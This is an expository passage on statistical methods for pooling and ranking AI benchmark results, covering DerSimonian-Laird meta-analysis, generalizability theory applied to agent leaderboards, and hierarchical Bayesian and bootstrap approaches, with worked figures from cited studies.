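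*Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026) pools correlations in a study of dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by damage to the nervous system. The study measures how clearly the internal representations of HuBERT, a speech model trained on English audiobooks, separate different kinds of sound, such as the nasal "m" and the non-nasal "b". If the method works, the separation should be weaker for speech from people with more severe dysarthria.

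Muller and colleagues calculated the correlation between separation and severity within each of eight speech collections, then pooled the correlations with DL. Raw scores are hard to compare across collections. Even among healthy English speakers, the average separation of nasal sounds was 4.76 in one collection and 1.91 in another, a gap they attribute mainly to recording conditions and the speaking task. A shift that raises all the scores in a collection equally doesn't affect the correlation within it, just as subtracting one model's score from another's removes a benchmark's difficulty.

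The pooled correlations for five consonant features were between −0.50 and −0.56, with an I² of 87% to 92%. Muller and colleagues also calculated HKSJ intervals, and all five excluded zero (p < 0.013). Two of the prediction intervals included positive correlations, even though the correlations in all eight collections were negative.

The size of the correlation depends partly on who is in each collection. For nasal sounds it was −0.92 in a Mandarin collection and −0.40 in an English one, a gap of more than seven standard errors on the pooling scale. The Mandarin collection has 56 speakers, of whom 25 are healthy and 14 severely affected. The English one has 188, of whom 159 are mildly affected, five severely, and none healthy. A correlation is usually weaker when most people have about the same severity, so the method could work equally well in both groups and still produce quite different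 correlations.

The average of about −0.5 therefore depends partly on how researchers recruited speakers, but its negative sign is less sensitive to recruitment. If each collection were equally likely to show a positive or a negative correlation, the chance of all eight being negative would be 1 in 256.

### What does an average over chatbots describe?

Medical researchers have pooled language models' exam results much as they pool clinical trials. Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, combined 39 studies and found a pooled accuracy of 63.7% (interval 60.3% to 67.1%), with an I² of 91.5% and a prediction interval from about 30% to 92%. They used DerSimonian-Laird only to check their main random-effects analysis.

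The studies tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as well as Bing Chat, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2 and several versions of Claude. Dashti and colleagues searched for studies in January 2025 and published in May 2026, so even the newest models were well out of date by publication. The tests ranged from 10 to 1,461 questions, and the studies' researchers wrote many of the tests rather than taking them from an official exam.

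In one of the studies, scores on the same 151 questions varied by model, with GPT-4o at 72%, GPT-4 at 62%, Gemini 1.0 at 44% and GPT-3.5 at 25%. But separating the models doesn't remove the disagreement, because GPT-4's results ranged from 26% on 30 prosthodontics questions to 94% on 16 general dentistry questions.

The pooled accuracy of 63.7% describes the typical result in dental papers from a particular period, rather than the accuracy of any one chatbot. It would have been higher if more researchers had paid for GPT-4. The interval is narrow because many results were pooled, and a student can't use it to judge how far to trust a particular chatbot. The conclusion that language models have "moderate accuracy" doesn't apply to models released since.

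The results also aren't independent. Dashti and colleagues analysed each model in a study separately, and one study tested nine models on the same 25 true-or-false questions.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pools 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024 and reports an overall diagnostic accuracy of 52.1% for generative AI. Models changed so much in those six years that the average has no obvious use.

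*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* gives more useful results because it reports a separate average for each model, such as 95.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 89.4% for GPT-4o. It covers 120 evaluations in nine languages. The model, exam and language together explain 89% of the heterogeneity that a single pooled accuracy would leave unexplained, whereas the twelve study features in the sentiment meta-analysis explained only a third of the heterogeneity in its own results.

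DL works better when researchers hold the AI system fixed. Witowski, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication*, tested one AI system on five groups of patients. They scored how well it ranked patients by the risk of their cancer returning, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.62, 0.67, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74, with a random-effects average of 0.71 (interval 0.68 to 0.75). Q, calculated from the published intervals, is about 4.3, close to the 4 expected from chance alone. Five groups are too few to rule out real differences between them, but the average at least describes one system doing one task.

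### When the direction is more useful than the average

| Results pooled | Number | I² | Pooled value | Direction of the individual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics problems | 12 | 91% | −12.8 points | 9 down, 3 unchanged |
| Geoscience problems | 12 | 95% | +13.1 points | 6 up, 4 down, 2 unchanged |
| Chemistry problems | 12 | 95% | −5.3 points | 5 down, 3 up, 4 unchanged |
| Speech collections | 8 | 87–92% | −0.50 to −0.56 | All negative |
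| Dental exam studies | 39 | 91.5% | 63.7% | None, since accuracy has no natural zero |

I² is about 90% in every row, so it can't be used to decide which of these averages are worth reporting. The signs of the individual results are more helpful. In economics and speech, the effects vary in size but share the same sign, and much of the variation has mundane causes, such as the range of severity among the speakers. In chemistry and geoscience, the sign itself varies, so anyone deciding whether to include examples needs to know which problems the examples help with.

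The direction of the changes can also mislead. Seven of the economics problems started at 100%, so their accuracy could only fall or stay the same, and four of the nine falls were 4 points or less. The five large falls are much better evidence than the total count of nine falls.

Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Average accuracy in economics fell by 6.4 to 10.3 points in all three, so the fall is unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.2. But all four models answered the same 12 kinds of problem, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds.

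## Do models that separate the sources of variation do better?

The four models in the economics experiment all answered the same 12 kinds of problem, so statisticians would call the data crossed. Most AI leaderboards are crossed in several ways, because many models take the same benchmarks, attempt the same items and run in some of the same scaffolds. DL puts all disagreement beyond sampling error into one variance, τ². With crossed data, an evaluator can instead estimate a separate variance for each source of disagreement, then work out what kind of extra testing would make a comparison more certain.

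### Generalizability theory

Exam boards have long faced a similar problem. A student's mark on an essay paper depends on the student, the questions and the examiner, and on combinations of these, such as when an examiner likes one student's style. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much variation comes from each source. It then predicts how well the marks would rank the students if the board had chosen other questions and examiners.

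Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to AI agents, with models in place of students and scaffolds in place of examiners. Their main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, and consist of 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The runs cover 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, which range from airline customer service to reproducing published research. (A model with two settings for reasoning effort counts as two models.)

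Each run either solves its task or fails. The statistical model treats the log-odds of success as a sum of separate effects for the AI model, the scaffold, the benchmark, the item, and several combinations of these. For example, the model-benchmark effect is how much better the AI model does on that benchmark than its general level and the benchmark's difficulty predict. Each kind of effect has its own variance, V.

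Suppose an evaluator tests every model on b benchmarks with n items each, in s scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting ranking is

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + error)

where

error = V(model × benchmark)/b + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(model × benchmark × scaffold)/(bs) + V(model × item)/(bn) + V(rest)/(bns)

V(model) is the variance of the models' general levels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The other terms are as follows:

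- V(model × benchmark)/b comes from models that suit particular benchmarks. It plays the part of τ²/k in DL, and only more benchmarks can reduce it.
- V(model × scaffold)/s comes from models that suit particular scaffolds, whatever the benchmark.
- V(model × benchmark × scaffold)/(bs) comes from models that suit a scaffold only on some benchmarks.
- V(model × item)/(bn) comes from models that are unusually good or bad at particular items.
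- V(rest)/(bns) is mostly the luck of a single run. The log-odds scale fixes this variance at π²/3, or 3.29.

The difficulty of the benchmarks doesn't appear, because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score and leaves the ranking alone.

Reliability runs from 0, where the ranking is all error, to 1, where it has no error. If the effects are normally distributed, a ranking with a reliability of 0.5 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order 75% of the time. This rises to 83% at a reliability of 0.75 and 90% at 0.9.

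### Why more tasks hardly help

The table applies the formula, using Hardy and colleagues' estimates, to two ways of allocating 450 runs per model in a single scaffold. V(model) is 0.61.

| Source of error | Variance | One benchmark, 450 tasks | Nine benchmarks, 50 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | 0.270 | 0.030 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.034 |
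| Model × item | 0.77 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Rest | 3.29 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Total error | | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Reliability | | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The published figures for this comparison are 0.44 and 0.75. They differ slightly from figures calculated with a single value for each variance because Hardy and colleagues average over the uncertainty in that value.

With 450 tasks, luck and unusual tasks contribute almost nothing to the error. Doubling the number of tasks in each of the nine benchmarks would leave the reliability at 0.75. Splitting the same 450 runs between two scaffolds, with 25 tasks per benchmark, would raise it to 0.83. DL shows only that adding tasks eventually stops helping, whereas the separate variances also show what to add instead, in this case a second scaffold.

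Even with a reliability of 0.75, the leaderboard may still fail to separate two similar models. The difference between two models' levels has twice the error variance of a single level, so its standard error here is √(2 × 0.20), or about 0.64 in log-odds. For a 95% interval to exclude zero, one model would have to lead by about 1.25, which is the gap between solving a task 50% and 78% of the time. Reliability also depends on which models are in the ranking. If the models' general levels were only half as spread out, and nothing else changed, the reliability of the nine-benchmark ranking would fall from 0.75 to 0.43. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about frontier models, which tend to be close together.

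### The part that DL misses

For a lead measured in one scaffold, DL's τ² corresponds to twice the sum of the model × benchmark variance and the three-way variance, since both effects change from benchmark to benchmark. A model that suits the scaffold gains equally on every benchmark, so the model × scaffold effect shifts the lead by the same amount on each one and leaves Q unaffected.

The estimates from Hardy and colleagues give an idea of its size. If an evaluator runs nine large benchmarks in one scaffold and pools the leads, DL will report only about a third of the true variance on average. Even if the evaluator knew τ² exactly, a nominal 95% interval would contain the models' true average lead across scaffolds only about 74% of the time. (A buyer who will use the same scaffold doesn't have this problem, because the advantage is real for that buyer.)

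Using a different scaffold for each benchmark, but the same one for both models, would turn the shared shift into ordinary disagreement between benchmarks. DL would then include it in τ². The average would also be more accurate, with a standard error of about 0.40 instead of 0.62. An evaluator who can't fit a more detailed statistical model can still improve a DL interval this way.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

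A buyer choosing a finished product needs to rank systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, while a researcher may want to rank the models themselves. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of both rankings for each benchmark, along with the highest reliability the model ranking could reach with unlimited tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Models, unlimited tasks |
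|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
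| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks systems well, but some rank models much better than others. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability could rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The figures for systems can be high simply because one scaffold is much better than another, since differences between scaffolds are included in what the evaluator wants to measure. The figures also apply only to new tasks from the same benchmark.

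The low figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. On USACO, a set of programming olympiad problems, 13 models were tested in 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models did. With so little overlap, the data can hardly distinguish a good model from one that suits its scaffold. A related measure of how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models is 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

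The estimation method can matter as much here as it did for DL. Hardy and colleagues fitted five kinds of statistical model to each benchmark. Across these models, the estimated share of variation due to the scaffold ranged from 2% to 47% for GAIA, a test of general assistants. With two scaffolds, estimating that share is about as hard as estimating τ² from two studies.

### Does the adjusted ranking predict other benchmarks?

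Hardy and colleagues tested their ranking of models against four benchmarks not used in the estimates, measuring agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. Where one of the nine benchmarks overlapped with an outside test, they removed that benchmark and refitted the statistical model.

| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain mean of scores | Adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard v4 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
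| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Average | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.789 means about 89% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 73% for 0.463. The adjusted ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but every interval for the improvement includes zero, and three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models.

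The plain mean is also a weak baseline. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, so a model tested mainly on hard benchmarks gets a low mean. A simple correction for difficulty, like the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, might produce much of the improvement without separating the other sources of variation.

The full set of agent evaluation runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. When they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but a different model came first in about one draw in six. A cheap evaluation may be good enough to sort models into rough groups but not to identify the best one.

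### Separating items from luck

The same approach works inside a single benchmark. In a February 2026 NIST report, Andrew Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models, which treat item difficulties as draws from a distribution, to estimate generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar items and not just the benchmark's own. They tested 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

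On GPQA Diamond, the mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as averaging, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and the checks can expose problems with the benchmark itself. For instance, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned.

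NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of language models scored about the same, 83%, but with different sources of variation. One task has questions about simple tables, and the other is to judge whether an argument is logically valid. On the tables, the models tended to get a given question either always right or always wrong. On the arguments, they were less consistent from run to run, but the questions differed less from one another. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would therefore put more of the budget into new questions for the tables, while repeat runs are more useful for the arguments.

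Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use the same separation to predict results from five attempts at each question. They estimated how often a model would succeed in every one of 60 attempts, and how its chance of at least one success would grow with more attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, their average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for a simple calculation. But separating the sources of variation can't make up for a shortage of items. On sets of 30 mathematics problems, their error was still 4.8 points, compared with 12.9 for the simple calculation, and the 95% intervals for one such set were 25 to 30 points wide.

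Either method could give an evaluator a better estimate and standard error for a single benchmark to enter into DL, but neither combines benchmarks.

### Borrowing information between benchmarks

Hierarchical models can also improve the estimate for each individual benchmark. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for data in which repeat runs belong to items, items to subdomains, and subdomains to domains. A low score on one reasoning benchmark then slightly lowers the estimate for another. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and DL's own quantities are enough to show how it works:

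adjusted lead = mean + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (lead − mean)

In the five-benchmark example, the DL mean is 6.3 points and τ² is 20.8. A leads by 16 points on benchmark 5, with a standard error of 4, and the adjusted lead is 11.8. On benchmark 1, where the standard error is only 1, the lead only moves from 4 to 4.1. The less precise a result is, the more it moves toward the mean. Adjusting benchmark 5 this way helps if it is exchangeable with the others, but introduces an error if it tests something A is really unusually good at.

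A fully Bayesian version also averages over many plausible values of τ², so it doesn't need a correction like HKSJ. But the evaluator has to specify a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, before seeing the results. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where an ordinary t-test is unreliable. The prior also has the most influence in those evaluations.

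Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, inadvertently show how much influence it can have. Their model needs only the number of right answers on each test and the test's size. In the model, the true success rates on a benchmark's tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape is determined by the data.

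Longjohn and colleagues simulate two models, A and B, taking three tests. On the first test, A gets 100 of 200 questions right and B gets 115. On the other two, which are much larger, both get exactly half right. B is truly 2.5 points better on the first test, and the models are truly equal on the others. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers, gives an interval for A's average lead of −5.9 to 1.0 points. The hierarchical model gives −2.1 to −0.3, which excludes zero, and Longjohn and colleagues present this as the correct conclusion.

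But the priors already favoured B. They were equivalent to about 4,000 imaginary answers per model on each test, with A getting 50% right and B 52.5%. If both models had got 100 questions right on the first test, the same priors would still have given an interval from about −2.0 to −0.2. With equal priors for the two models, the interval would have included zero. A reader who saw only the final interval could not tell that the conclusion came from the prior.

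With weak priors and plenty of data, the choice of method made little difference. Longjohn and colleagues applied both methods to 19 image-recognition tasks with at least 711 test images each. The two best models had average accuracies of 68.0% and 67.6% under either method, and neither method found a significant difference between them. (They had to simulate the individual answers from the published accuracies.)

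A more recent comparison supports the hierarchical approach for smaller samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML paper, compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic one. It reports that methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates. On the agentic benchmark, hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is weaker evidence for the hierarchical method than accuracy would be, because a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

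Evaluators who don't want to choose priors can use a hierarchical bootstrap. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes one for agents that operate computer applications. Within each application, it resamples scenarios, then test conditions within each scenario, then individual runs. Resampling only the runs would greatly understate the uncertainty. The procedure keeps the set of applications fixed, so its interval applies only to those applications and would need to be wider for a claim about new ones.

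### When the sources argue against one score

Estimating the variances separately can also show whether an average is worth reporting. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between the models' general levels accounted for 66.7% of the variation. On reasoning tests, the largest source of variation was the combination of model and benchmark, at 46.3%. They conclude that a single average for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

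DL would have detected heterogeneity between the reasoning benchmarks but wouldn't have compared it with the size of the general differences between models. That comparison determines whether an average can rank the models. The 46.3% figure is rough because it comes from only seven models. Part of it may also reflect differences in test format, because the reasoning group mixes mathematics problems that require a written answer with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

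Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for additional sources of variation in more than 4,000 Open LLM Leaderboard entries. They grouped the entries by architecture, contributor, and type of release or further training. The contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than either of the other groupings. The contributor category also reflects how people documented and submitted their entries, so this result doesn't show that some contributors build better models.

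Many of the 4,000 entries were modified copies of a few base models. Treating them all as independent would overstate the precision of any general conclusion, as would counting four labs' runs of five benchmarks as 20 independent results.

*AI Cartography* also compares six possible structures behind the scores. The preferred one has a general ability plus a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks. It predicted held-out answers somewhat better than a structure with only a general ability, with an average error of 0.21 instead of 0.23. But a structure with six unrelated abilities did almost as well, at 0.22, so this test is weak evidence about how much the benchmarks have in common.

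Larger models usually score higher, and *AI Cartography* measures how consistent that relationship is. For plain scores, the slope had a reliability of 0.53, meaning it varied between groups of entries by almost as much as its average. If the slopes follow a bell curve, larger models would score lower in about one group in seven. The slope for estimated general ability was much more consistent, with a reliability of 0.97.

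### What the extra detail costs

These methods need more detailed data than a table of percentages, and evaluators often don't publish it. Hardy and colleagues used the outcome of every run, and *HiBayES*, the software for the UK institute's framework, works on logs from the Inspect evaluation tool.

The tests also have to overlap, because if each model ran on only one benchmark, nobody could tell a good model from an easy benchmark. On the Princeton leaderboard, nine models ran on all nine benchmarks and one scaffold ran on eight, which links the results across benchmarks. But 11 of the 13 scaffolds each ran on only one benchmark, so the data can't show whether those scaffolds work well in general or just suit their benchmarks.

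The variances remain uncertain even with almost 30,000 runs, because those runs cover only nine benchmarks. The standard deviation of the model × benchmark effect has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.80 in log-odds, which corresponds to a variance between about 0.01 and 0.64. The results also depended heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separated the models most clearly. Removing it lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

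Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The main fit took about five and a half hours on a laptop, and refitting the model without each benchmark in turn took 57 hours. DL takes a fraction of a second, but five hours on a laptop costs little compared with running the agents.

All of these methods still require the exchangeability judgement. The formula from Hardy and colleagues treats benchmarks as draws from a collection of similar agent evaluations, and scaffolds as draws from those in current use, but developers often build a scaffold for a particular benchmark. The theory requires the evaluator to name each of these populations, which is better than leaving them implicit, but naming them doesn't show that they exist. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also doesn't correct for selective reporting.

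### When DL is all the data allow

Most published comparisons include too little data to separate the sources of variation. A developer's announcement typically gives one score per model on each benchmark. An evaluator can look up the number of items and calculate approximate standard errors, but can't divide the remaining disagreement among scaffolds, items and benchmarks. For a claim about similar benchmarks, such data support at most a method with a single variance, such as DL or REML with an HKSJ interval.

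Without the answers to individual items, even the standard errors are approximate. The evaluator has to treat the two models' errors as independent, although models tend to fail the same items. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, the true standard error of the lead is only about 70% of the calculated one, as Longjohn and colleagues point out. The evaluator then subtracts too much sampling error from the observed disagreement, which makes τ² too small and the leads look more consistent than they are. When the benchmarks are equally precise and the estimate of τ² stays above zero, the overstated sampling error and the understated τ² cancel in the interval for the average lead.

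If several labs publish results for the same benchmarks, a multilevel meta-analysis can estimate separate variances for the labs and the benchmarks. If many AI models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, an evaluator can estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. But when the only data are one AI model's lead over another on each benchmark, the additional variances in a more elaborate statistical model would have to come from its priors.
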